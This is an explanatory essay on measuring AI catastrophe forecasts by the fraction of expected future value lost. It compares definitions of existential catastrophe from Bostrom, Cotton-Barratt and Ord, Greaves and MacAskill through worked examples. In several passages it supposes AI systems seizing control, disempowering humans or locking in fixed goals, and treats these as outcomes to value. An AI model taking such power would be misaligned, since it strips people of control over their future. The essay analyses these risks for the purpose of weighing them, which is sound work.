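# Lost future value as a common measure for AI catastrophe estimates

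## What is an existential catastrophe, if it need not be extinction?

An existential catastrophe is an event that ruins humanity's long-term future. Human extinction is the clearest case, but most writers also include disasters that people would survive, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny. Researchers, policymakers and industry leaders now estimate how likely artificial intelligence is to cause such a catastrophe, usually as a single percentage called P(doom). They define "doom" in different ways. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, lists extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilization as the usual meanings.

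Suppose that Ana and Ben each put the risk from AI at 10%. Ana means a 10% chance that AI kills everyone. Ben means a 10% chance that humans permanently lose control of their future, which includes extinction but also outcomes in which most people live on in comfort. Ana may also see a 30% chance that humans lose control but survive, which her 10% leaves out. Ben may think extinction very unlikely, or it may make up most of his 10%. Even if they agreed on every probability, they could still disagree about how much there is to worry about. Ben might regard a comfortable but powerless humanity as almost as bad as extinction, or as a disappointment that people could live with.

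Real estimates have the same problem. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put a question from a survey of AI researchers to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10%. The question asks about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so this 10% measures something different from both Ana's and Ben's figures. A contributor to the online discussion *Low P(x-risk) as the bailey for low P(doom)* argued that a 20% chance of doom is compatible with a 90–98% chance of existential catastrophe. The difference could come from futures where AI systems take nearly all of the reachable universe and leave humans the Solar System. Many people would not call that doom, but humanity would have lost almost everything it might have had.

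### Expected value

One definition of existential catastrophe, based on expected value, seems to offer a way to compare AI catastrophe estimates. Expected value is the average of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

Suppose the future could go three ways: a flourishing civilization with a value of 100, a poor and stagnant one with a value of 20, or no civilization, with a value of 0. If the chances of these are 60%, 30% and 10%, the expected value of the future is 0.6 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.1 × 0 = 66. This number measures how good the prospects are before anyone knows which future will happen.

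Now suppose a small group seizes power with the help of an AI system. Nobody dies, but the chance of flourishing drops to 10%, the chance of stagnation rises to 80%, and the chance of no civilization stays at 10%. The expected value of the future falls from 66 to 10 + 16 + 0 = 26, a loss of 40, or about 61%.

### Three definitions and two tyrannies

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) compared two existing definitions of existential catastrophe and proposed a third. The simplest of the three defines it as extinction, the end of our descendants' existence. They liked how crisp this definition was, and advised people to keep saying "extinction risk" when they mean extinction, because everyone understands the term.

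Their objection to the extinction definition is a story about a totalitarian regime that takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion, with no chance of escape. It lasts for thousands of years, until ash from a supervolcano makes agriculture fail for decades and no humans survive. Under the extinction definition, the eruption is the existential catastrophe. But most of the damage occurred when the regime took over, and after that it was only a matter of time before something caused extinction. The timing matters when reading forecasts, because someone who counts only extinctions before 2100 would record no existential catastrophe this century if the regime took over in 2050 and the eruption came in the year 6000.

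Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, had already given a wider definition, probably the one that other writers cite most. It defines an existential risk as one that threatens to bring a premature end to the intelligent life that began on Earth, or to cause "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Bostrom roughly estimates that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, it has room for at least 10<sup>16</sup> more human lives, even without space travel. Because the definition covers only a premature end, Bostrom counts a civilization that realizes a reasonably large part of its potential and dies out when the universe runs down as an existential success.

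Bostrom sorted existential risks into four classes. In the first, humanity dies out early. In the second, it survives but never reaches technological maturity, meaning something close to the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. In the third, it reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed. In the fourth, it reaches maturity in good shape but is later ruined. Bostrom pointed out that facts alone are enough to identify the first two classes, but identifying the last two requires a value judgment. The concept therefore involved evaluation well before anyone defined it in terms of expected value.

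This definition handles the supervolcano story well, since humanity's potential is gone from the day the regime takes over. In Cotton-Barratt and Ord's second story, a totalitarian regime again takes control of the Earth, but there is a slight chance that humanity will someday escape. It seems wrong to deny that this takeover is an existential catastrophe, because people have the same reasons to prevent it as to prevent the first one. But if humanity does escape, calling it an existential catastrophe becomes very odd, because the loss was not permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord traced the difficulty to the idea that potential is either there or gone. They wrote that potential "isn't binary" and that the regime curtails it without eliminating it.

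Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore defined an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". In the second story, suppose the future is worth 100 before the takeover, life under the regime is worth nothing, and escape would restore everything. Suppose also that the chance of escape is around 1%, as in a similar case the philosopher Hilary Greaves later used in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). The takeover then cuts expected value from 100 to 1, so it is an existential catastrophe whatever happens afterwards. If the last hope of escape later disappears, expected value falls from 1 to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count that as another existential catastrophe, since all the remaining expected value is lost. If humanity escapes instead, expected value returns from 1 to 100. They called such an event an existential eucatastrophe, borrowing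 J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale.

The definition also applies to regimes from which escape is more likely. If the chance of escape is 40%, the takeover loses 60% of expected value. Whether that is "a large fraction" depends on a threshold that Cotton-Barratt and Ord did not set. Greaves suggests 90% but also finds 50% reasonable, and this takeover is an existential catastrophe only under the 50% threshold. She has also refined what the fraction is measured against and what it means for an event to cause the loss.

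Five years after the joint report, Ord (2020) returned to the language of potential in *The Precipice*, defining an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". The definition includes cases in which a remote chance of recovery is left, as Convergence Analysis, a group that studies existential risk, explains in an essay on these definitions. Ord deliberately leaves the thresholds vague, with the proviso that "very little remains". A tyranny with a 1% chance of escape would therefore count, while one with a 40% chance probably would not. Ord also counts an event that freezes civilization in its present state, provided that civilization's potential is much greater. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate a child, where nobody suffers at the time and the harm shows only in the life the child never gets to lead.

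These definitions often agree, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord themselves said. If everyone dies next year and nothing of value takes humanity's place, that is an existential catastrophe under all of them. They differ on futures in which someone still exists, and much of the worry about AI concerns such futures.

### Four outcomes

Published estimates of AI catastrophe cover four main outcomes. The first is human extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses the word strictly, so a disaster that killed billions would not count if some people survived.

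Disempowerment means that humans permanently lose the power to steer their future, though some or all of them may survive and perhaps live well. It could happen without an AI revolt. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how machines could replace people little by little as workers, decision-makers, artists and even companions, until the feedback that has kept societies responsive to human needs breaks down.

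In a lock-in, values, institutions or a distribution of power become effectively permanent. Rulers have always needed supporters, who can change their minds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that AI could remove this check because loyal automated armies and bureaucracies would let leaders rely on far fewer people, and permanent loyalty is much easier to secure from AI systems than from humans. The same systems could preserve a good constitution, so how bad a lock-in is depends on what it preserves.

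AI succession means that AI systems come to run the world in humanity's place, whether they take over or humans hand them control. Opinions about its value differ more widely than for any other outcome. Bostrom imagined a rich and capable civilization of machines without consciousness, arguably with nobody to enjoy the wealth. Greaves argues that replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if the successors have the intelligence and sentience that made humans matter. Definitions of existential catastrophe allow for this view because they can count such successors as part of humanity. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, and Ord, in a passage reproduced in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, extends the word to any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to.

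One event can fit several of these categories at once. If AI systems seize control, kill most people, keep the rest as dependants and pursue fixed goals forever, that is succession, disempowerment and lock-in together, and it also becomes extinction if the survivors die out. The separate probabilities therefore cannot simply be added. Suppose a forecaster gives AI takeover a 10% chance and extinction a 6% chance, and believes that extinction would come only through a takeover. The chance of at least one of them is 10%. Adding them gives 16%, which counts the extinction futures twice. Sienicki and Sienicki, whose list of endpoints is slightly different, also allow for overlap when they combine their endpoints into a single existential event.

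### From a definition to a scale

The expected-value definition suggests how Ana and Ben could compare their forecasts. Choose a reference value, meaning the value of the future against which to measure losses. Give each outcome a loss share, the fraction of the reference value that it loses. Then multiply the loss share by the outcome's probability and compare the products. With some arbitrary loss shares, and with Ben's 10% covering only futures in which humans survive, the result might look like this:

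| Forecast | Probability | Loss share | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: everyone dies and nothing of value replaces them | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Ben, if he thinks survivors without power would have little worth having | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Ben, if he thinks they would still have most of what matters | 10% | 30% | 3% |

The products all have the same unit, the percentage of the reference value that each person expects to lose to a given outcome. They also include losses from outcomes that are not severe enough to count as existential catastrophes. For example, an outcome with a loss share of 30% falls below a threshold of 50% or 90%, but a 40% chance of that outcome gives an expected loss of 12%, which is more than Ana expects to lose through extinction.

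Cotton-Barratt and Ord offered their definition to settle which events count as existential catastrophes. They didn't assign loss shares or propose a method for comparing forecasts. Two of their choices make the definition harder to turn into a unit than the arithmetic suggests. First, by "value" they meant whatever we care about and want in the world, which doesn't settle any of the loss shares, much as "desirable" didn't in Bostrom's wording. Second, they had objective probabilities in mind, whereas Ana and Ben are reporting how strongly they believe something. To use the scale, Ana and Ben would first have to agree on which future to measure the losses against, and then supply the loss shares themselves.

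## Future value lost is a fraction of what?

To say that an event destroys 60% of the future's value, a forecaster has to define both zero, the value of a future with nothing left to lose, and the reference value, that of a future that counts as having lost nothing. Many writers leave at least one of these unstated. Cotton-Barratt and Ord wrote of "a large fraction of expected value" but didn't define zero. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) puts existential catastrophe at the upper boundary of a graph of severity, but reports finding no numerical version of the term in the literature and says the boundary is only illustrative.

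### Painless extinction as the benchmark

Greaves supplies a zero. For her, the value of the future of humanity is the amount of value that would disappear if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. The loss share of an event C is then the fall in expected value that C brings about, divided by the fall that painless extinction would bring about:

loss share of C = [E(now) − E(C)] ÷ [E(now) − E(X)]

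E(now) is the expected value of the future as things stand, E(C) is the expected value if C happens, and E(X) is the expected value if humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. There is more than one way to calculate E(C), which matters when an event is a sign of disaster but not its cause, but the fraction has the same form each time. C is an existential catastrophe if its loss share is greater than the catastrophe threshold, which Greaves calls α. She suggests values of both 90% and 50%, and thinks this looseness is desirable because existential catastrophe is itself a vague concept.

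The formula doesn't depend on where the value scale starts. In the earlier example of a group that seizes power with the help of AI, expected value fell from 66 to 26, and a future with no civilization was worth 0. The loss share is 40 ÷ 66, or about 61%. If someone also counts 1,000 units of happiness among distant aliens who will never hear of humanity, expected value falls from 1,066 to 1,026. Dividing 40 by 1,066 gives less than 4%, which makes the takeover look trivial. But Greaves's denominator subtracts the value of extinction, which would leave the aliens' 1,000 units in place. The denominator is therefore 1,066 − 1,000 = 66, and the loss share is still 61%. The top and bottom of the fraction are both differences, so adding the same amount to every outcome changes neither.

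A painless extinction counts as a loss of 100%, so the suffering in a real extinction would add to that. If humanity starved to death over ten years, the loss would be slightly more than 100%. If the future held permanent, widespread misery, the loss could be far greater.

Greaves acknowledges that all of this assumes early extinction would be enormously bad. Some people doubt this because they give so much priority to preventing suffering, and others think that humans do more harm to animals than their own lives are worth. On such views the formula can fail. Suppose someone values the future at −10 and extinction at 0. With a threshold of 90%, an event counts as an existential catastrophe if it causes a fall in value greater than 0.9 × (−10) = −9. An event that changes nothing causes a fall of 0, so it would qualify. Greaves says that people with these views need a different benchmark, such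 as one that considers only the intrinsic value of human lives.

### A scale from 0 to 1

Greaves measures losses against what people can expect now. MacAskill (2025) uses a much more demanding reference in *Better Futures*, a series of essays on how to improve the futures in which humanity survives. In one essay, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse assign a value of 0 to extinction without successors and 1 to a best feasible future, which is as good as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

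A percentile depends on a probability distribution, so we need to specify whose distribution to use. If it were the reader's own at the time of reading, the reader could never find out that they had been wrong about how good the best feasible future is. If it changed along with the world's prospects, any action that improved every outcome would also raise the standard used to judge those outcomes. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore imagine an observer who is much better informed than anyone today but still can't predict how chaotic processes will turn out.

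With extinction valued at 0 and a best feasible future at 1, any future in between can be valued by comparing it with a gamble. For example, a future in which humanity lives comfortably on Earth forever, but never achieves much more, can be compared with a gamble that has a probability *p* of a best feasible future and otherwise leads to extinction. The gamble probably seems better than the comfortable future if *p* is 99.9%, and worse if *p* is 0.1%. Somewhere in between, the two are equally good, and that *p* is the value of the comfortable future, because the gamble has an expected value of *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*. Someone who settles on 30% values the comfortable future at 0.3, which is a loss share of 70% against the best feasible future.

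Like the Celsius scale, which puts the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100, the value scale has two fixed points and equal steps between them. Going from 0.10 to 0.20 is worth as much as going from 0.45 to 0.55. The method comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility, which deals with one person's preferences. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply it to which prospects are better overall. They add that someone can think a gamble better and still think it wrong to take, because it would impose an enormous risk on other people.

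The resulting numbers may be hard to accept. MacAskill and Moorhouse believe that many futures that seem wonderful are worth little on this scale, because a single moral flaw could remove most of the value. If so, a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction would be better than a guarantee of one of these futures, which they concede isn't intuitively obvious. A future worth 0.1 might be delightful to live in and far better than the present, but it would be only as good as a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction.

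The gamble works only for people who can rank any two prospects. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that existential catastrophe is better treated as a family of endpoints than as a linear scale of damage, since biological survival, civilizational capacity and meaningful agency are different aspects of a future. For example, a large, healthy population might be powerless forever, while a disaster that killed an extraordinary number of people might leave survivors who could rebuild. Someone who cannot compare these two outcomes may be unable to give a value for *p*. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the assumption that everything can be ranked "very substantive" and mostly set aside views that reject it. A single number also doesn't show which aspect of the future was lost, so anyone deciding how to prevent the loss would need the list of endpoints.

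The zero point of the scale can also vary. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to the essays, defines value as the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe, so extinction has a value of 0. But if life from Earth went extinct, aliens might settle some of the space it could have reached, and use it well. AI systems that took over and filled that space with something worthless would prevent this, so their takeover would have a value below 0. For this case, Forethought proposes setting 0 at such a takeover instead, which puts extinction well above 0 because extinction leaves room for the aliens. If there are no aliens, the two zero points are practically the same.

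### What humanity's potential could mean

Ord defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which also seems to imply a reference value, but he doesn't specify it. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes him as making "a deliberate choice not to define" exactly how the set of possible futures determines potential. Some AI forecasts that use his definition leave the value unspecified too. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) adopted it and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, which Carlsmith raised to more than 10% a year later. These figures estimate the probability of losing humanity's potential, not how much that potential is worth.

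In a note to *The Precipice*, Ord considered two ways to make potential precise, and Greaves objects to both. One defines potential as the value of the best future that is still possible, so an existential catastrophe would be an event that drastically lowers that value. Greaves's first objection is that events may never make a future literally impossible. Even after extinction, there is a minuscule chance that a quantum fluctuation would restore humanity atom for atom. The best possible future would then be as good as before, and extinction wouldn't reduce potential at all. Counting only realistic possibilities might avoid this problem, but whether a possibility is realistic depends on its probability, and Greaves argues that once probabilities come in, it is most natural to use expected value.

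Greaves's other objection is a case she calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", which resembles Cotton-Barratt and Ord's second story and gives humanity about a 1% chance of escape. In the best future still possible, humanity escapes soon and everything afterwards goes superbly, so the best case has hardly changed even though expected value has fallen sharply. She concludes that an event can be an existential catastrophe just by making much worse futures much more likely.

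The scale that runs from 0 to 1 avoids this problem because it measures expected value, which falls by 99% in this case. The best feasible future only marks the top of the scale and stays fixed when the regime takes over.

Ord's other option is to define potential as the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible policy. Because this definition includes probabilities, it can count as a large loss a regime that people have only a 1% chance of overthrowing however well they act. Greaves objects that many scenarios are catastrophes precisely because nobody expects humanity to follow the best policy. If a dictator could restore democracy tomorrow but never will, potential in this sense barely falls, because the best policy for humanity includes restoring democracy, yet nearly everything of value is gone in practice. Someone deciding what to do might still want to know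 how much good conduct could achieve, but a forecaster needs to know what will probably be lost, given how people are likely to behave. Greaves concludes that talk of potential is harmless as long as it means expected value.

### One forecast, three percentages

MacAskill illustrates the case for better futures with figures close to his own views. In his example, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, where "surviving" means avoiding any near-total loss of value, including one that leaves people alive. If humanity survives, the future will on average be 10% as good as a best feasible future. The expected value of the future is therefore 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.08.

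If the reference is present expected value, as in Greaves's formula, someone with this forecast has an expected loss of zero. A catastrophe takes the future's value from 0.08 to 0, a loss of 100%, and survival takes it from 0.08 to 0.10, a gain of 25%. The average change is 0.8 × 25% − 0.2 × 100% = 0. It is zero for every forecast, even one with a 99% chance of catastrophe, because the values expected under each possible outcome, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities, always average out to the value expected now (the law of total expectation).

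If the reference is the value expected when no catastrophe occurs, 0.10, the expected loss is 0.02 ÷ 0.10 = 20%. This equals the probability of a catastrophe because every catastrophe in this example destroys all future value.

Expected value falls 92% short of the best feasible future, and very little of that shortfall comes from catastrophes. Preventing all of them would raise expected value from 0.08 to 0.10, a gain of 2 percentage points. Perfecting the surviving futures while leaving the 20% risk of catastrophe in place would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 72 points. The remaining 18 points require doing both, because a future saved from catastrophe would then be worth 1 instead of 0.10.

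The comparison is sensitive to the two inputs. The table uses the example above and three other pairs of figures from MacAskill and Forethought.

| Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Gain from preventing all catastrophes | Gain from perfecting surviving futures | Ratio of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
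| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |

These ratios compare the sizes of two problems and leave out how hard each is to solve. MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view is that surviving futures are hard to improve.

The gain of 2 points also assumes that a future saved from catastrophe would be as good as one that was never in danger. Forethought gives an example in which this is false. In it, the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% if it survives, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. The overall risk is still 20%, and the average of 19% and 1% is still 10%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, so the saved future is worth only 1.9% on average. Preventing all catastrophes would then gain 0.38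 points.

Now return to MacAskill's original figures and suppose that an event leaves the expected value of the future at 0.04. Perhaps AI systems take over all important decisions and humans live on without power. The loss depends on the reference:

| Reference | Reference value | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Present expected value | 0.08 | 50% |
| Value expected if no catastrophe occurs | 0.10 | 60% |
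| Best feasible future | 1 | 96% |

With a threshold of 90%, this event is an existential catastrophe only when the loss is measured against the best feasible future. With a threshold of 50%, it also qualifies when measured against the value expected if no catastrophe occurs. It does not qualify against present expected value, because that loss is exactly 50% and Greaves's formula requires a loss greater than the threshold.

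The best feasible future is a poor reference for deciding what counts as a catastrophe, because even the average surviving future in MacAskill's example loses 90% of its value. Cotton-Barratt and Ord saw a similar problem in Bostrom's definition. They read it as comparing humanity with its most optimistic potential, which makes failing to achieve something extremely good a catastrophe in itself. Forethought avoids this by counting an outcome as a near-total loss only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of 0. But a future worth 0.005 would then count as survival, even though it loses about 94% of the present expected value of 0.08 and so meets even Greaves's stricter threshold. People who agree on all these numbers could therefore still disagree about whether humanity had suffered an existential catastrophe.

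### Choosing a reference for forecasts

Present expected value suits Greaves's purpose, which is to judge a particular event from a particular point of view. It is less suitable for comparing forecasts, because the denominator differs between forecasters, who can then report different losses for a future they value equally. Suppose two forecasters agree that a surviving future is worth 0.10 on average and that a comfortable future without power is worth 0.04. One thinks the chance of extinction is 20%, and the other thinks it is 60%. Both consider the powerless future too unlikely to affect the averages. The first forecaster's present expected value is 0.08, so the powerless future loses half of it. The second forecaster's is 0.04, so the powerless future loses nothing.

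The denominator also changes over time. In Cotton-Barratt and Ord's example, a regime takes over, leaving a slight chance of escape, and later that chance disappears. Each event destroys nearly all the expected value remaining at the time, but the takeover cuts expected value from 100 to 1 and so does 99 times as much damage as the later loss.

If the reference is the value expected when no catastrophe occurs, both forecasters would say that the powerless future loses 60%, and their different views about extinction would affect only their probabilities. This reference also makes it easy to compare catastrophes with smaller losses. In an example from *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), governments must decide whether to form a strong world government to stop terrorists from using advanced bioweapons. It would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to 0% but make civilization 5% less valuable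 forever. The gain is 1% of the reference value and the loss is 5%, so the world government is the worse option, although someone who counted only existential catastrophes would choose it.

This reference can be circular, because it depends on which futures count as catastrophes, and that can depend on the reference. Suppose nine in ten of the surviving futures are worth 0.02 and one in ten is worth 0.82, for an average of 0.10. Measured against that average, a future worth 0.02 loses 80%, so with a 90% threshold it isn't a catastrophe. But a forecaster could just as well start by calling these poor futures catastrophes. The only futures without a catastrophe would then be worth 0.82, and measured against that, a future worth 0.02 loses about 98%, which makes it a catastrophe. Both classifications are internally consistent, but the expected loss is 20% under the first and about 90% under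 the second. Forecasters can avoid this by agreeing in advance on a list of catastrophes, such as extinction and permanent disempowerment, and describing each by what happens in it rather than by how much value it loses.

Another possible reference is the world without the AI system. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that a comparison with the best case can't separate helpful AI from harmful AI. An AI system that raised the expected value of the future from 0.08 to 0.30 would still leave it 70% short of the best feasible future. They instead use a "baseline value", the value attained if nobody deploys the AI agent. Minor damage, such as a robot knocking over a vase, also brings value below this baseline without being a catastrophe, so they need a second point to measure how bad the damage is.

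Marklund and colleagues use an "orthogonal value" as that second point. This is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences, such as one in which the state of the world is random at every step. The closer the result comes to this value, the more the AI has undone what people have built up. Marklund and colleagues reject the worst possible outcome as the second point because the usual worry is an AI that pursues the wrong goal, and such an AI would probably do less harm than a malicious one. People who cut down a rainforest do great harm to its animals, but less than if they set out to torture them.

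Comparing an AI future with one without advanced AI is a good way to judge whether an AI system has made things worse. Most forecasts of AI catastrophe need a different comparison, because the losses they concern include the benefits of AI that goes well. If the future were worth 0.05 without advanced AI and 0.10 with AI that goes well, an AI future worth 0.05 would lose nothing relative to the no-AI baseline, but it would lose half of the value people could have had.

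The most suitable reference for comparing forecasts is therefore the value expected if no catastrophe occurs, with extinction without successors as the zero and an agreed list of catastrophes. However, this reference doesn't show how much is at stake. If Ana thinks a surviving future is worth 0.10 and Ben thinks it is worth 0.50, both will say that extinction loses 100%, although Ben believes it would destroy five times as much. They should therefore also state the reference value on the scale from 0 to 1. Measuring against the best feasible future would show the stakes, but it would make the risk of catastrophe harder to see. In MacAskill's example, preventing every catastrophe would only reduce the shortfall from 92% to 90%.

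## When does an event count as having caused the loss?

The expected value of the future can fall without anything going wrong. Suppose astronomers discover that the universe is much smaller than everyone thought, so a flourishing civilization would have far less room to grow. Carlsmith points out that if an existential catastrophe is just a large drop in expected value, and expected value depends on what people believe, this discovery could be an existential catastrophe. Yet it would only lower people's estimate of the future's value without destroying any of that value, since the universe was always that small.

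The same could happen with news about AI. If a laboratory publishes strong evidence that nobody can control advanced AI systems, forecasters will lower their estimates of the future's value, even though the publication may have made the future safer by alerting people.

Greaves traces the difficulty to two gaps in the definition. The value of each possible future is fixed, so an event can lower expected value only by changing the probabilities, but the definition does not specify whose probabilities count or what it means for an event to "bring about" a change in them. Changes in people's actual beliefs are the wrong measure. If everyone died tomorrow, nobody would be left to become more pessimistic, and a bad day or a tingle in the little finger might make someone despair of humanity without harming it. Greaves therefore uses evidential probabilities, which are the probabilities that a body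 of evidence supports, whether or not anyone has worked them out. But the astronomers' discovery is good evidence, so it still changes these probabilities.

A definition could instead ignore expectations and count only what an event actually leads to. Greaves considers this reasonable, but it has an odd result. Suppose helping a stranger across the road slightly changes who is born in later generations, and this leads to a permanent dictatorship a century later. Helping the stranger would then be an existential catastrophe, even though nobody could have foreseen the dictatorship and walking past might just as easily have ended in disaster.

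### Secret Lock-in

Greaves compares the options using a case she calls "Secret lock-in". A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for most people. A resistance movement forms, and people hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But powerful AI technology has made the regime permanent, and only its inner core knows this. Eventually the public finds out. Intuitively, the existential catastrophe was the takeover, not the public's later discovery that the regime was permanent.

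Some invented numbers show how the definitions differ. Let a future in which the regime falls be worth 100, and let a permanent dictatorship be worth 0, the same as extinction. Before the discovery, the public's evidence supports a 20% chance that the regime is permanent, so the expected value of the future is 80. If the regime is permanent, there is a 50% chance that strong evidence of this will come out. If it isn't, there is a 1% chance that equally strong but misleading evidence will come out. That gives four possibilities:

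| | Evidence of permanence comes out | No such evidence comes out |
|---|---|---|
| The regime is permanent | 10% | 10% |
| The regime will fall | 0.8% | 79.2% |

Conditioning on an event means treating it as just learned. Conditioning on the discovery keeps only the possibilities in the left-hand column and scales them up to total 100%. The chance that the regime is permanent rises to 10 ÷ 10.8, or about 93%. Expected value falls from 80 to about 7, a loss of 91%, so the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe even with a threshold of 90%.

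Counterfactual imaging instead estimates what would change if the event happened, given everything that was already true. Collins (1996), in *Supposition and Choice*, explains the difference with a picture from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. In it, mud covers a table, each point on the table is a way the world might be, and the thickness of the mud at that point is its probability. Conditioning wipes away all the mud outside the region where the event happens, whereas imaging moves each bit of that mud to the nearest point inside the region.

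Here, the closest world with the discovery to one with a permanent regime and no discovery also has a permanent regime. Probability therefore moves from right to left along each row, from worlds without the discovery to worlds with it. The chance that the regime is permanent stays at 20% and expected value stays at 80, so the discovery causes no loss.

Imaging follows only the effects of an event, and finding out that the regime is permanent doesn't make it permanent. Similarly, the astronomers' announcement doesn't shrink the universe. If people found strong evidence that the regime was permanent, it probably would be. Greaves calls this thought tempting but misleading here, because it reasons backwards from the evidence to its cause. Imaging would include any harmful effects of the discovery itself. For example, if the news led the resistance to give up, and this cut the chance of overthrowing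 the regime from 80% to 60%, the discovery would cause a loss of 25%.

Using objective chances, which don't depend on anyone's evidence, also gives the intuitive answer. Once the regime has its AI technology, the chance of recovery is close to zero. Expected value therefore collapses at the takeover, and the discovery can't lower it further.

It is hard to decide which chances to use when calculating expected value. If the laws of physics are deterministic, the actual future always had a probability of 1 at the level of particles, so no event changes expected value. Greaves instead uses theories that describe the world on a larger scale. In these, a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis could be "somewhere between one out of three and even", as President Kennedy put it. But chemistry, psychology and social science describe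 the world at different levels, and it isn't clear which level's chances to use.

Greaves prefers evidential probabilities with imaging, mainly because the choice of level makes objective chances unhelpfully complicated. She calls this only an inclination and says others might reasonably prefer objective chances. She also thinks it matters little whether the discovery counts as a catastrophe. Calling it one probably wouldn't waste resources, since people can't make bad news about the regime less likely without also making good news less likely. But it would matter when adding up expected losses, because a forecaster who listed both the takeover and its discovery would count the same loss twice.

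Her preferred version has trouble with past events. Suppose a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010 and everyone has known about it since. By 2023 the evidence already includes the takeover, so imaging on it changes nothing, and it seems not to count as a catastrophe. She suggests that one could instead use the evidence people had before the takeover.

The size of the loss also depends on how the event is described. Suppose the evidence before the takeover gave any such regime a 20% chance of being permanent. The event "a dictatorship takes over" then reduces expected value from 100 to 80, a loss of 20%, while "a permanent dictatorship takes over" reduces it to zero. If we use objective chances instead, the takeover in Secret Lock-in eliminates nearly all expected value under either description.

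### Successive losses and recoveries

Cotton-Barratt and Ord count a takeover and the later loss of any chance to escape as two existential catastrophes, but their percentage losses can't be added. Suppose an AI takeover cuts the expected value of the future from 100 to 10, and the collapse of the surviving human settlements later cuts it from 10 to 1. Each event removes 90% of the remaining expected value. Adding the percentages gives 180%, but the total loss is 99% of the original value. If one event removes a fraction *a* and a later event removes a fraction *b* of the remainder, the total fraction lost is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

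The losses are 90% and 9% of the original 100, so they can be added. Two forecasts that start from different dates therefore need a common reference value before anyone combines them.

Percentages are just as awkward for recoveries, or existential eucatastrophes. If a regime's takeover reduces expected value from 100 to 1 and humanity's escape restores it to 100, the takeover is a 99% loss and the escape is a 9,900% gain, although both change expected value by 99 points. The origin of life was probably a eucatastrophe too, since it may have greatly raised the expected value of the planet's future. Greaves lists friendly advanced AI among the possible future examples.

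A simple model from Greaves implies that whether AI going well would be a eucatastrophe depends on what people expected beforehand. Suppose the future is worth 100 if AI goes well and 10 if it goes badly, and both are equally likely. Expected value is then 55, and either outcome changes it by 45, or about 82%. In this case, reducing the risk of the bad outcome is the same task as increasing the hope of the good one, and a forecaster who lists both has described one uncertainty twice. If people were already 99% sure that AI would go well, expected value would be 99.1. A good outcome would then add less than 1%, while a bad one would still lose about 90%.

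### Losses that don't last

In another of Greaves's cases, "Short-lived astronomical suffering", a powerful sadist creates a vast number of people this century who live in unrelieved torture. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal. If there are enough victims, their suffering could reduce expected value by as much as extinction would. Greaves admits that the case is unrealistic, but it shows that a large loss of expected value needn't be permanent. She adds permanence to her preferred definition to focus attention on the disasters that people actually worry about, which reduce value across the whole future.

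Greaves counts a loss as permanent only if it persists when people measure value from each later date onwards. The sadist's crime isn't permanent by this test, since the future from 2200 is as good as it would have been without the crime. If people always measured value from the 2020s onwards, the crime would count as a permanent loss, because the victims' suffering can never be undone.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* makes a similar distinction for AI. It reserves "strict" loss of control for harm from which no later action could enable society to recover, and calls less absolute cases "bounded". The loss may also be more permanent in some extinctions than in others. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Greaves's paper, estimates that if an asteroid like the one that struck 66 million years ago wiped out humanity, there would be about a 0.05% chance that no other intelligent species evolved while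 the Earth was still habitable. This relies on the highly speculative assumption that such a species would take 132 million years on average to evolve. A hostile AI system that stayed in control could prevent any such replacement, so Grilo considers extinction of that kind a clear existential risk.

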